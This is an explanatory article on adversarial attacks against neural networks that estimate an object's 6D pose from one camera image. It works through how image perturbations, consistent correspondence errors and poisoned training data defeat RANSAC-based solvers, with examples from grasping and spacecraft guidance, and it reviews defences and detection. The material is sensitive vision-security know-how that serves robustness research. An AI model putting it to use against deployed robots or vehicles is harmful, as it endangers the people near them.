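# Adversarial attacks on monocular 6D object pose estimation in autonomous driving and robotic grasping

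## What monocular 6D pose estimation is and what an attacker can change

Monocular 6D object pose estimation means working out, from a single colour image, where a known object is and which way it faces. "Monocular" means using one ordinary camera with no depth measurement, and "6D" refers to the six numbers being estimated, three for position and three for orientation. Engineers want these estimates for robotic grasping, augmented reality and autonomous driving.

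Current estimators rely on neural networks, and an attacker can make these give wrong outputs by changing an image in carefully chosen ways too slight for a person to notice. Researchers first studied this weakness in image classification. In *Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to object pose, and they say they were the first to do so. They used recorded images of household objects and did not test a car or a robot arm, so their results are only indirect evidence about driving and robotic grasping.

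### From pixels to a rotation and a translation

To pick up an electric drill from a cluttered desk, a robot has to estimate the drill's rotation R and translation t from a photograph. R is a 3×3 matrix that converts directions in the drill's own coordinate system into directions in the camera's, and t is three numbers that give the position of the drill's origin relative to the camera. With both, the robot's software can compute where the handle is and how to turn the gripper. A vehicle needs R and t for the car ahead, because that car's distance and heading determine whether the vehicle has to brake. Xiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) note in *PoseCNN* that t determines where the object appears in the image and how large it is, while R changes how its shape and texture look.

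The pinhole camera model ties the pose to the pixels. For any point X on the object's 3D model,

$$
Z\begin{bmatrix}u\\ v\\ 1\end{bmatrix}=K\,(RX+t),\qquad K=\begin{bmatrix}f_x&0&p_x\\ 0&f_y&p_y\\ 0&0&1\end{bmatrix}
$$

Here X gives the point's three coordinates in the object's own coordinate system, and RX + t gives them in the camera's. Z is the point's depth, its distance along the camera's viewing axis. The point appears at pixel (u, v). K contains the camera's focal lengths in pixels, f_x and f_y, and its principal point (p_x, p_y), the pixel where the viewing axis meets the image.

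A single camera locates an object less precisely in depth than sideways, because without a depth sensor the estimator has to infer distance mostly from the object's apparent size. Suppose the focal length is 600 pixels and a 10 cm object sits one metre away, so that it covers about 60 pixels. A one-pixel error in the object's sideways position in the image shifts the estimated position by less than 2 mm, but a one-pixel error in its apparent size changes the estimated depth by more than 1.5 cm.

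### Three classes of model

These systems often solve the Perspective-n-Point (PnP) problem. *Semantic keypoint-based pose estimation from single RGB frames* (Schmeckpeper, Osteen and colleagues, 2022) defines this as computing a pose from correspondences, each of which pairs an image point with a point on the object's 3D model. A PnP solver looks for the rotation R and translation t that project the model points as close as possible to their paired image points.

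RANSAC (random sample consensus) fits a model to data even when some of the points are badly wrong. It repeatedly picks a few points at random, computes the solution they imply and counts how many of the other points fit it. It keeps the solution that fits the most points, so a few bad points have little effect on the result.

Zhang and colleagues sort pose models into three classes by what the network outputs, and they picked one model from each class to attack.

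Direct methods output the pose itself. PoseCNN, for example, locates the object's centre in the image, estimates its distance, and gives the rotation as a quaternion (a four-number encoding). GDR-Net (Wang, Manhardt and colleagues, 2021), the direct model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, is more of a hybrid. Its first network takes a zoomed-in view of the object and predicts a 64×64 map of correspondences, a mask of the visible object, and a rough division of its surface into regions. A small second network, Patch-PnP, then converts the correspondences and regions into R and t. Patch-PnP replaces PnP and RANSAC with a learned, differentiable function, which Wang and colleagues wanted so that they could train the model end to end. *GAP-GDRNet* (2026) adapts the design to spacecraft.

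Keypoint methods predict where a few chosen points on the object appear in the image, then use a geometric solver to compute the pose. *PVNet* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2018) finds these keypoints by voting. At every pixel on the object, the network predicts the direction to each keypoint (in the final version, eight surface points and the object's centre). The system picks two pixels at random and takes the point where their predicted directions cross as a candidate position. Each pixel on the object then counts as a vote for the candidate if its predicted direction points there to within about 8 degrees. From many such candidates, the system computes an average position and an uncertainty for each keypoint, and its geometric solver, PnP, gives less weight to the uncertain ones. Zhang and colleagues describe keypoint methods as solving a "RANSAC-based" PnP problem, which does not quite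 fit PVNet because it uses RANSAC in the voting, before PnP, and its final solver does no random sampling.

Dense coordinate methods predict, for every pixel on the object, the 3D coordinates of the surface point visible there. This gives up to a few thousand correspondences instead of nine. *CDPN* (Li, Wang and Ji, 2019) feeds them to PnP with RANSAC but keeps only the rotation. A separate branch of the network regresses the translation directly from the image, bypassing the robust solver, because small scale errors in the predicted coordinates had led to large depth errors.

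### Known objects, familiar categories and new objects

GDR-Net, PVNet and CDPN are instance-level estimators, which means they handle particular objects, such as a specific drill or egg box, whose exact 3D models were available during training. Zhang and colleagues limit their study to this setting.

Category-level estimation does not require an exact model of the object. The system uses general information about a category, such as cars or chairs, to handle a member of that category that is new to it. Schmeckpeper and colleagues represent the object as a deformable shape, which is an average 3D shape plus a weighted sum of typical variations, and solve for the weights together with R and t. Novel-object methods such as FoundationPose (2024) aim to handle objects that were absent from training.

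The distinction matters when papers name autonomous driving as an application. A warehouse robot may well have a 3D model of every item on its shelves, but a vehicle cannot have one of every car, cyclist and fallen branch. Driving systems therefore usually solve a related problem instead, and an attack on an instance-level estimator is only indirect evidence about those systems.

### How researchers score a pose

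The usual yardstick is ADD, the average distance of model points. Place the 3D model once in the true pose (R, t) and once in the predicted pose (R̂, t̂), and average how far each point has moved:

$$
e_{\mathrm{ADD}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in M}\left\lVert(\hat{R}x+\hat{t})-(Rx+t)\right\rVert
$$

M is the set of m points on the model. By convention, a pose counts as correct if this distance is below 10% of the object's diameter. For symmetric objects, which look the same in several orientations, researchers instead measure the distance to the closest model point, which is called ADD-S. In LINEMOD, the standard test set, they use ADD-S for the egg box and the glue bottle.

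Papers use "ADD" for two different quantities. In *Deep Object Pose Estimation for Semantic Robotic Grasping of Household Objects* (2018), it is the distance, so lower is better. Zhang and colleagues use it for the share of images that pass the 10% test, so higher is better. They write the attacker's goal as minimising ADD, which makes sense only if ADD is the share. *6DAttack* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines ADD as a distance and gives the share a separate symbol, but then reports ADD in per cent. "ADD accuracy" is a clearer name for the share.

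Two other tests are common. A predicted pose passes the 5 cm, 5 degree test if its translation error is below 5 cm and its rotation error is below 5 degrees. It passes the 2D projection test if the model's points, projected into the image, land on average less than 5 pixels from where the true pose would put them.

The same predictions can score very differently on these tests. Li and colleagues give the example of the ape, a small figure in LINEMOD, whose estimated rotation can be off by as much as 23 degrees and still pass the ADD test, while its translation must be right to within 1 cm. For objects of this size, ADD accuracy mostly measures translation, whereas the 5 cm, 5 degree criterion mostly measures rotation. Without its separate translation branch, CDPN met the 5 cm, 5 degree criterion on 94.27% of images but reached an ADD accuracy of only 75.04%. Adding the branch raised ADD accuracy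 to 89.86% and barely changed the other score. On the ape, PVNet passes the 2D projection test in 99.23% of images but the ADD test in only 43.62%, probably because an error in depth hardly moves the projected points.

None of the thresholds comes from a particular task. *DenseFusion* (2019) gives 2 cm as the tolerance of most robot grippers. For an object 10 cm across, the ADD threshold is 1 cm, so a pose can fail the test and still be accurate enough for grasping.

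Three datasets supply most of the images:

- LINEMOD, in its usual form, has 13 sequences of about 1,200 images, each with the true pose of one household object amid clutter.
- LINEMOD Occlusion takes 1,214 images from a single LINEMOD sequence and adds true poses for eight objects, many of them partly hidden.
- YCB-Video (YCB-V), which Xiang and colleagues recorded for PoseCNN, has 133,827 frames from 92 videos of 21 objects such as cracker boxes and mustard bottles.

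Without an attack, PVNet's ADD accuracy averages 86.27% on LINEMOD and 40.77% on LINEMOD Occlusion, so a low score under attack means little without the clean score on the same dataset.

### The perturbation and its budget

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an image I, chosen so that the estimator returns a wrong pose for I + δ. The attacker may be content with any wrong pose or may aim for a particular one, which is harder. To keep the change inconspicuous, researchers set a perturbation budget ε, the largest change they allow to any pixel value:

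$$
\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon
$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each of the three colour channels. Zhang and colleagues use ε = 16, about 6% of that range, and say that the field generally considers this imperceptible, citing work on image classification. This budget still gives the attacker a lot of freedom, because a 640×480 colour image contains 921,600 values and the attacker sets each one separately. The attacker can choose small changes whose effects add up inside the network, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

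### What the attacker has access to

Descriptions of attacks often run together two questions: what the attacker knows about the model, and what the attacker can physically or digitally alter.

The most useful knowledge an attacker can have is the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to each pixel, and use them to push the prediction towards a wrong pose. This white-box attack is realistic if the operator runs a publicly released model unchanged. Otherwise the attacker has to copy the weights from a device or get them from an insider.

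An attacker without the model's weights may still be able to submit images, read the pose estimates, and search for a harmful change by trial and error. Such a query-based attack needs an interface that accepts images chosen by the attacker, and usually many queries. A cloud service or a purchased copy of the same robot might allow this, but a robot in someone else's factory normally would not.

An attacker who has neither the target model's weights nor its outputs is left with a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and hoping that it also works on the target. Zhang and colleagues propose one such attack, U6DA. Its surrogate is a segmentation network (one that labels each pixel with the object it belongs to) trained on LINEMOD images of the same objects that the pose models handle, so the attacker still needs to know what those objects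 are.

All three can be ways of computing altered pixel values, which then have to reach the estimator. The perturbation is specific to one image, which does not exist until the camera has taken it, so the attacker cannot add the perturbation to the physical scene. The attacker therefore needs write access somewhere between the sensor and the network: to the camera's driver software, the link that carries the video, or the disk where images wait for processing. Stored images are the easier target. An attack on live video also has to be fast. PVNet processes 25 images a second, but at the 0.08 seconds per step that Zhang and colleagues report, their five steps take about 0.4 seconds per image on a high-end graphics card.

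An attacker who can rewrite camera frames on a robot's computer may well be able to copy the network's weights from the same machine. This weakens the usual case for calling transfer attacks more realistic than white-box attacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are impractical in many applications because the attacker sees only the network's output. An attacker with access to the frames could also replace them with completely different pictures, but a small perturbation would help hide the attack from anyone who later looks at the footage.

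An attacker can change the physical scene by placing an object or a printed pattern where the camera will see it. This requires some access to the place but none to the computer. It is less precise than editing the image directly because the attacker cannot set individual pixels, and the pattern has to keep working as distance, viewing angle and lighting change.

Finally, an attacker can tamper with the training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in view. Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who inserts a rendered 3D object into a small share of a dataset's images and changes their pose labels to match the desired error. This attacker does not control the training and can only publish the poisoned dataset, or a model trained on it, online. The attack works only if someone downloads the dataset or model and uses the resulting model, and the trigger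 object later appears in front of the camera.

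## How a small image change becomes a wrong pose, and why RANSAC does not stop it

In a two-stage pipeline, a neural network predicts correspondences and a geometric solver computes a pose from them. A successful attack must make the network misplace points in a way that still causes the solver to compute a wrong pose.

Misleading the network is the easier part, because the attacker can choose small changes whose effects add up. In a weighted sum of all the values in a 640×480 colour image, with weights of equal magnitude, changes that match the signs of the weights move the result nearly a thousand times as far as random changes of the same size typically would. A real network is far more complicated than one sum, so the figure only illustrates why tiny changes can matter.

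Zhang and colleagues describe RANSAC-based PnP as "known to be robust to noise", which is right for errors that are inconsistent with one another. But if the errors are consistent with the same wrong pose, RANSAC can select that pose, and the solver then returns it with many apparent inliers.

### From pixels to millimetres

This example uses a focal length f of 572 pixels, about that of the LINEMOD camera, and an object 102 mm across, about the size of LINEMOD's ape, at a distance Z of one metre. The ADD limit for this object is 10.2 mm, consistent with the 1 cm that Li and colleagues give for the ape's translation.

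If the network shifts every keypoint sideways by Δu pixels, the solver moves the object sideways by about

$$
\Delta X=\frac{Z}{f}\,\Delta u ,
$$

which is 1.75 mm per pixel. A shift of five pixels gives 8.7 mm and passes the test, while six pixels give 10.5 mm and fail.

Errors in apparent size do far more damage. An object of diameter D covers s = fD/Z pixels, here about 58, so the solver in effect computes the depth as Z = fD/s. A small error Δs then changes the depth by

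$$
\Delta Z\approx-\frac{Z}{s}\,\Delta s=-\frac{Z^2}{fD}\,\Delta s ,
$$

or about 17 mm per pixel. An error of 0.6 pixels is enough to fail the ADD test. Because of the Z² in the formula, the same one-pixel error costs almost 70 mm at a distance of two metres.

The ADD test is most tolerant of rotation errors. It allows the ape to turn by up to 23 degrees in the image plane, which would move the ape's edge by nearly 12 pixels. An attacker can therefore lower ADD accuracy most effectively by making an object look slightly too large or too small.

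The same reasoning extends to any pattern of keypoint errors. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, write PnP as a least-squares problem: find the pose that minimises the summed squared distances between the detected keypoints and the projected model points. Put the errors of K keypoints into one list e of 2K numbers. Let J be the matrix that gives how far each keypoint moves in the image when one of the six pose numbers changes slightly. For small errors, the resulting pose error is then approximately

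$$
\delta\approx(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}e .
$$

This formula splits e into two parts. The part that a change of pose could have produced becomes pose error. The rest remains as reprojection error, the gap between the detected keypoints and the projected model points.

Nine keypoints have 18 image coordinates, but a pose has only six numbers. If the keypoint errors are random and equally large in all directions, on average only a third of their total squared size affects the pose. With 1,000 correspondences the share drops to 0.3%, which is why dense methods average out random noise so well. An attacker can avoid this averaging if the perturbation can push the errors into the six patterns that a change of pose would produce. Luo and colleagues work in the opposite direction, deriving permitted keypoint errors from a permitted pose error, as a step towards certified bounds.

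### How RANSAC deals with scattered errors

Plain least squares is sensitive to even a single bad point. If one of nine keypoints is wrong by 100 pixels, the average keypoint position moves by 11 pixels, enough to displace the object by about 19 mm. The network may not prevent such errors, because in the methods that *Single-Stage 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2019) reviews, it predicts each correspondence independently, and only the RANSAC-based PnP solver afterwards makes them consistent.

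For pose estimation, RANSAC works like this:

1. Pick n correspondences at random. Here n is usually four, since three points can fit up to four different poses and a fourth point settles which one is right.
2. Compute the pose that these four imply.
3. Project the model's other points with that pose. Count as an inlier every correspondence whose projected point lands within a set tolerance, say 3 pixels, of its paired image point.
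4. Repeat N times and keep the pose with the most inliers.
5. Recompute the pose from all its inliers and ignore the other correspondences.

The number of repetitions follows from the share w of correct correspondences. A random sample contains only correct ones with probability wⁿ, so all N samples contain at least one error with probability (1 − wⁿ)ᴺ. To get at least one clean sample with probability p, set this equal to 1 − p and solve:

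$$
N=\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-w^{n})} .
$$

To have a 99% chance of drawing at least one sample of four correct correspondences, RANSAC needs 72 samples if half the correspondences are correct and about 2,900 if a fifth are. It can therefore find the right pose even when most correspondences are wrong, provided that the wrong ones are scattered. Scattered errors are consistent with unrelated poses, so a pose computed from a sample containing them fits few of the other correspondences.

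RANSAC's job is much easier on clean images. *Supplementary Material of CDPN* (Li, Wang and Ji, 2019) varied the maximum number of RANSAC iterations and measured how often CDPN passed the 5 cm, 5 degree test. CDPN passed on 93.68% of images with five iterations and 94.30% with 20, and going beyond 50 brought no further gain. By the formula, five samples of four are enough only if about 88% of the correspondences are correct, so CDPN's correspondences are probably very good on clean images.

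An attacker who will accept any wrong pose can scatter the correspondences. If a system stops after 100 samples, about 46% of the correspondences must be correct for a 99% chance of drawing at least one sample with no wrong correspondences. If only 5% are correct, the system needs roughly 737,000 samples for the same chance, which is too many to run in real time. But the winning pose then has few inliers, so a system that checks the inlier count could detect the failure.

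### Errors that agree

Suppose the network outputs 100 correspondences. Of these, 40 are scattered, 25 are correct, and 35 are wrong in the same way, with each image point 12 pixels too far to the right. At one metre, this is a sideways error of about 21 mm, twice the ADD limit.

A sample of four from the correct group yields the true pose, which gets 25 votes. A sample of four from the shifted group yields a pose 21 mm to the side, which gets 35 votes. RANSAC keeps the shifted pose, recomputes it from the 35 wrong correspondences and discards the 25 correct ones as outliers. More repetitions do not help, because the wrong pose gets more votes. RANSAC is also likely to find the wrong pose first, since a random sample falls entirely within the shifted group about four times as often as within the correct group.

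RANSAC selected the wrong pose even though the shifted correspondences supporting it made up little more than a third of the total. The 40 scattered correspondences support no pose, so 26 shifted ones in agreement would have been enough to outnumber the 25 correct ones.

The inlier tolerance also matters. If it were 8 pixels and the shift were 7, both groups would count as inliers of either pose, and the final fit would land between the two poses, about 7 mm from the true one. If every correspondence shifts together, RANSAC counts them all as inliers of the wrong pose.

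There is one kind of agreeing error that RANSAC cannot detect even in principle. Suppose that the network predicts the right surface points but makes the whole object 3% too large, so that each model point X becomes 1.03X. Then

$$
R(1.03X)+1.03\,t=1.03\,(RX+t),
$$

and the factor 1.03 cancels in the projection, because the camera model divides by depth. The pose (R, 1.03t) fits the enlarged points exactly as well as (R, t) fits the original ones. Every reprojection error stays the same and so does every vote, yet at one metre the estimated object has moved 30 mm further away.

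While looking for the cause of CDPN's poor depth estimates, Li and colleagues multiplied the network's predicted coordinates by 1.03 and solved for the pose again with PnP and RANSAC. The share of ape images with a translation error under 2 cm rose from 45.9% to 90.76%, presumably because the network had been predicting the ape slightly too small. For the bench vise, the same scaling cut the share from 92.05% to 48.01%. The experiment shows that the solver passes a scale error in the coordinates through to the depth. It does not show that an image perturbation can produce such an error, because they changed the network's output directly.

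A set of errors matches a valid rigid pose if and only if a single rotation and translation would project every model point to its displaced position. Moving the object sideways, moving it towards or away from the camera, and turning it all produce such patterns. A uniform shift nearly matches a sideways movement, which shifts the object's nearer parts slightly more in the image than its farther parts. For the 102 mm object and a six-pixel shift, the difference is at most about 0.3 pixels, well within any usual tolerance.

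RANSAC can also accept errors that don't match any rigid pose exactly. Suppose the network stretches the object's width by 10% and leaves its height alone. No change of pose does this for most solid objects, so the solver settles on the closest fit, which enlarges the whole object by about 5%. This brings the estimate almost 50 mm closer to the camera and leaves errors of about 1.5 pixels at the edges. With a tolerance of 3 pixels, RANSAC accepts all the keypoints. It does reject larger distortions, such as keypoints that each move 10 pixels in a different direction.

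How closely the errors must agree with one another therefore depends on the attacker's goal. Guo and colleagues wanted their backdoor to make PVNet return a particular wrong pose, so they gave the keypoints a fixed, ordered offset. They judged that altering the segmentation masks instead "would fail due to disrupted geometry". Zhang and colleagues accepted any wrong pose, so the errors they caused did not have to agree as closely.

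### Where RANSAC sits in PVNet

PVNet's voting builds each candidate keypoint from two pixels, so n = 2 in the formula. If only a fifth of the pixels point the right way, 113 candidates give a 99% chance that at least one comes from two good pixels. With samples of four, reaching the same chance would take about 2,900 samples. The small sample size makes the voting very resistant to scattered errors.

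It is less sensitive to small shifts. From 30 pixels away, the voting tolerance of about 8 degrees allows a candidate to be about 4 pixels off to the side. Peng and colleagues weight each candidate hᵢ for keypoint k by the number of votes it receives, cᵢ. The keypoint's position is

$$
\mu_k=\frac{\sum_i c_i h_i}{\sum_i c_i}
$$

and its uncertainty is the weighted spread of the candidates, a 2×2 covariance matrix Σₖ. PVNet then finds the pose that minimises

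$$
\sum_k(\tilde{x}_k-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(\tilde{x}_k-\mu_k),
$$

where x̃ₖ is the position to which the pose projects the keypoint. The solver starts from a pose computed from the four keypoints with the smallest uncertainty and improves it step by step.

The weighting helps with keypoints whose votes spread widely, which often happens when part of the object is hidden. On LINEMOD Occlusion, it raised average ADD accuracy from 39.76% to 40.77%. But if an attack makes the pixels agree on a wrong position, the candidates cluster tightly, Σₖ is small, and the wrong keypoint gets a large weight. The final solver has no step that compares the keypoints with one another and discards any that do not fit.

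Training does not directly discourage this. *KVN* (2023) explains that the RANSAC and PnP steps in PVNet are not differentiable, so training minimises the error in the predicted directions, which does not necessarily maximise pose accuracy.

The segmentation mask determines which pixels vote. Suppose an attack shifts the mask but leaves the predicted directions unchanged. A round object 58 pixels across still shares 57% of its area with a mask shifted by 20 pixels, and about 20% with one shifted by 40. The shared pixels still point to the true keypoints. The rest of the mask covers background, where Peng and colleagues did not train the directions, so votes from there are likely to scatter. RANSAC handles that combination well, and the keypoints may hardly move.

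If the directions instead move with the mask, as if the whole object were somewhere else, the pixels vote consistently for displaced keypoints. The uncertainties then stay small and PnP returns a displaced pose. Zhang and colleagues plotted PVNet's masks and direction fields for the bench vise and the cat, and report that under attack these had "moved and slightly deformed", which fits this explanation. But they show only a handful of pictures, and do not report how many pixels voted for the wrong keypoints or how well the wrong poses fitted those keypoints, so scattered errors may also have played a part.

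### Where RANSAC sits in CDPN

In CDPN, a detector first finds the object, and the system crops the image around it and resizes the crop. The network then predicts a 64×64 map with four values at each position: three object coordinates and a confidence that the pixel belongs to the object. Pixels with a confidence above 0.5 become correspondences, and PnP with RANSAC computes a pose from them.

CDPN takes only the rotation from this pose. Its translation branch predicts how far the object's centre lies from the centre of the detected box, as a fraction of the box's width and height. It also predicts a depth, which the system rescales to undo the resizing. None of these numbers passes through RANSAC or any other geometric check. For the 102 mm object at one metre, an error of either just over a tenth of the box width or just over 1% in depth is enough to fail the ADD test. The test is lenient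 on rotation, which is the only part of the pose that RANSAC protects.

A displaced mask affects CDPN less than it affects a pipeline that takes the whole pose from PnP. Li and colleagues trained CDPN's coordinate prediction only on object pixels, so background pixels included by a displaced mask probably have scattered coordinates, which RANSAC can discard. If the coordinate map moves with the mask, all the correspondences shift sideways, and PnP puts nearly all of that shift into the translation, which CDPN does not use. A six-pixel shift changes the rotation by only about half a degree.

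This makes it doubtful that Zhang and colleagues' explanation holds for CDPN. They argue that moving the features the network relies on makes the RANSAC-based PnP solver go wrong. But their perturbation greatly reduced CDPN's ADD accuracy, which a simple sideways shift of the correspondences could not have done. More likely, the perturbation disturbed the translation branch, which shares its early layers with the coordinate branch, or distorted the coordinates badly enough to spoil the rotation. Separate rotation and translation errors would help to settle this, but they report only ADD accuracy for CDPN.

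Li and colleagues prepared the translation branch for ordinary detection errors by training it on crops whose position and size they varied randomly by up to a quarter. This should help when the bounding box is slightly off, but it gives no particular protection against a perturbation that changes what the network computes from a well-placed crop.

### What theory says about adversarial outliers

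Statisticians distinguish outliers that arise independently of the data from outliers that an adversary chooses. In the strong adversary model, the adversary sees all the correct measurements and may replace a fixed fraction of them with anything. Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, applies this model to problems that include finding an object's pose from a camera image. An "estimation contract" is a set of conditions on the measurements under which an algorithm is guaranteed to return an answer close to the truth.

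Carlone treats RANSAC as a fast, approximate way of solving a problem called consensus maximisation, which means finding the largest set of measurements that fit a single answer to within a given tolerance. For an exact solution of that problem, he proves a guarantee that holds if at least

$$
\frac{n+d}{2}
$$

of the n measurements are correct, where d is the smallest number of measurements that determines a unique answer. With 100 correspondences and d = 4, that means 52.

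Of the 100 correspondences, the 52 correct ones all fit the true pose, so the largest consistent set has at least 52 members. Any two sets of 52 drawn from 100 share at least four members, so the largest consistent set includes at least four correct correspondences. These constrain the estimate to the true pose, provided that every group of four correct correspondences determines the pose uniquely. This condition can fail, for example, if the points lie on a line. When it holds, the estimate is exact if the correct measurements contain no noise and the tolerance is zero. With noise or a nonzero tolerance, the possible error grows with the tolerance and with how weakly the shared points constrain the pose.

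The guarantee no longer holds when fewer than half of the measurements are correct. Carlone notes that when most measurements are adversarial outliers, they can all fit the same arbitrary answer and form the largest consistent set, so the result can be arbitrarily far from the truth. The same mistake can happen without an adversary when a robot estimates its own motion from points in a video. If a large moving object fills the view, most of the points lie on that object and move consistently with it.

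A better solver does not remove the problem. *End-to-End Probabilistic Geometry-Guided Regression for 6DoF Object Pose Estimation* (2024) describes how some pose estimators replace plain RANSAC with refined versions such as graph-cut RANSAC. These may search more efficiently, but in the example with 100 correspondences, the wrong pose would still have the most support.

Carlone shows that two other standard criteria have the same weakness. Truncated least squares adds up the squared errors but caps the penalty for each measurement. In the example, the shifted pose leaves 65 measurements with a penalty and the true pose leaves 75, so the shifted pose again scores better. Least trimmed squares keeps only a fixed number of measurements, the ones that fit best. Even if that number is set to 25, the exact number of correct measurements, the method could keep 25 of the 35 shifted ones and fit them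 just as well.

With so many adversarial outliers, Carlone proposes returning several estimates. List-decodable regression produces a short list of them. If the correct measurements meet certain conditions, at least one estimate is guaranteed to be close to the truth with high probability. In the example, a good list would contain both the pose with 35 supporters and the pose with 25. The robot or vehicle would still need other information, such as a depth measurement or a second view, to choose between them. Carlone tested the idea on a simpler problem, finding the rotation that aligns two sets of 3D points, not on the output of an attacked neural network.

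The strong adversary model also assumes that the adversary corrupts only a fraction of the measurements and the rest stay correct, but a perturbation spread over the whole image can move every correspondence at once. If each one moves by less than the tolerance, all 100 still count as correct in the theory, and the guarantee only limits how far the pose can drift. At 1.75 mm per pixel, a tolerance of 3 pixels allows a sideways error of about 5 mm. It allows a far larger error in depth, where a change of 0.6 pixels in apparent size corresponds to an error large enough to fail the ADD test.

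## Attacks that use the pose model's own gradients or outputs

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the gradient of the pose error to decide how to change each pixel. The simplest version changes them all in a single step.

### The gradient-sign step

Let L(I) be a pose loss, a number that grows as the estimated pose for image I gets worse. For a small perturbation δ,

$$
L(I+\delta)\approx L(I)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i,\qquad g_i=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_i}.
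$$

Each pixel value contributes one term to the sum, and each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ:

$$
\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_I L).
$$

This step raises the loss by about ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived it for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

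For a classifier, L measures how little probability the network gives to the correct label. For a pose model, the attacker can use the ADD distance, or a weighted sum of the translation and rotation errors. Since the ADD test is so sensitive to depth, the attacker could also push only the estimated depth up or down. With ε = 16 and a 640×480 colour image, to move the depth by 10 mm, one grey level of change in one pixel value needs to shift the estimate by less than a millionth of a millimetre on average.

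An attacker who does not know the true pose may use the model's own estimate for the clean image as the reference. The squared error then starts at zero, its minimum, where the gradient is also zero, so a gradient step leaves the image unchanged. A classifier's loss does not have this problem. With a pose loss, the attacker can avoid it by starting from a slightly noisy image or by aiming for a particular wrong pose.

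The linear approximation also gets worse as the image changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one:

$$
I_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{I,\varepsilon}\big(I_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_I L(I_k))\big).
$$

The clip function keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of α = 1 and, for ε = 16, took 20 steps. To reach a chosen wrong pose, the attacker sets L to the distance between the predicted pose and that pose, and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

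On an ImageNet classifier, the single step roughly halved accuracy even at ε = 2, the smallest budget Kurakin and colleagues tried, but larger budgets added little until ε passed 32. Repeated steps caused more errors than the single step when ε was below 48. They kept to ε ≤ 16 in their later experiments because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all.

### Choosing what counts as a failure

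Almost any change to the image moves a pose estimate a little, whereas a classifier's label changes only when the image crosses a decision boundary. Researchers therefore have to decide how large a pose error counts as a successful attack, and the reported success rate depends heavily on that choice.

Suppose an attack adds 8 mm to the estimated depth of LINEMOD's ape in every image. The ADD limit is 10.2 mm, so the attack never succeeds if the clean estimates were already 1 mm too far away and always succeeds if they were 3 mm too far away, even though it is equally strong in both cases. Reporting the size of the error avoids this problem but doesn't show whether the error matters. It is best to measure how the error affects the task, though this requires a simulation or a robot.

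### FGSM against a spacecraft's pose network

A network that outputs the pose directly is the easiest target because no solver interrupts the gradient. Wang, Aouf and colleagues (a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built GDR-Net) attacked a network that guides a spacecraft towards a satellite in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023). The result is weak evidence about current estimators because it is older and they designed the network themselves.

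They rendered 2,500 images for each of 13 approaches to the Jason-1 satellite, with the camera moving from 60 metres away to 10 metres. The network, a modified version of the image classifier Darknet-19, condenses an image into 1,000 numbers. Two output layers turn these into three numbers for position and six for rotation. On clean test images, the average errors were 0.49 metres and 0.68 degrees.

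They then applied FGSM with ε between 0.01 and 1, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Only the two smallest settings, 0.01 and 0.05, fall within Zhang and colleagues' budget of 16 grey levels. The others allow changes of 26 levels or more, and at ε = 1 the attacker can turn a black pixel white. Position errors grew with ε. Rotation errors stayed fairly stable up to ε = 0.1 and rose steeply above 0.3.

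The more useful test put the network in the guidance loop of a simulated spacecraft, which started 60 metres from the satellite and had to stop 10 metres away, to within one metre. Wang and colleagues attacked 5, 10, 15 or 20 consecutive frames, beginning at one of six distances. At ε = 0.05, about 13 grey levels, attacking 20 frames made the spacecraft miss its stopping point unless the attack began at 60 metres. At ε = 0.01, it never missed.

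They conclude that attacking more than 15 frames within 30 metres of the target usually causes a miss. Their results for 15 frames fit this at ε = 0.05, 0.3 and 0.5, but not at 0.1, where the spacecraft reached the target every time. Doubling the perturbation from 0.05 to 0.1 cut the number of misses from ten to two. This drop may be because a single large step can overshoot the region where the linear approximation holds. It may also be chance, since they list only one outcome per combination.

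The guidance rule is also very simple. As written, it sets the next position to the *estimated* position minus one metre, so an error in the estimate directly displaces the spacecraft. A real spacecraft has momentum, and its navigation software would normally combine the camera's estimates with other measurements.

To test the attack on real images, they photographed a one-ninth-scale model of the satellite in a laboratory and retrained the network on matching synthetic images. FGSM again had a large effect on position, but the rotation error typically stayed below one degree at every ε. The model satellite did not rotate during these recordings, so they were not a demanding test of rotation.

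### Detecting the attack from explanations

Wang and colleagues also built a detector. It uses SHAP values, which apply a method from game theory to divide a prediction among its inputs. Computing these for every pixel would take too long, so they computed them for the 1,000 numbers inside the network. With nine outputs, this gives a 9×1,000 table of contributions per image. An LSTM, a network designed for sequences, reads the nine rows and decides whether the image has been attacked.

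They trained the detector on 80% of a set of 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked samples. They then tested it on three new synthetic approaches and on the laboratory images, attacking frames in random bursts. The table shows the detector's accuracy next to the guidance test results; the synthetic figures are averages over the three approaches.

| ε (0 to 1) | Grey levels (0 to 255) | Misses listed, of 24 combinations | Detector accuracy, synthetic | Detector accuracy, real |
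|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 13 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 77 | 13 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 26 | 2 | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 10 | 99.99% | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0 | 97.67% | 90.44% |

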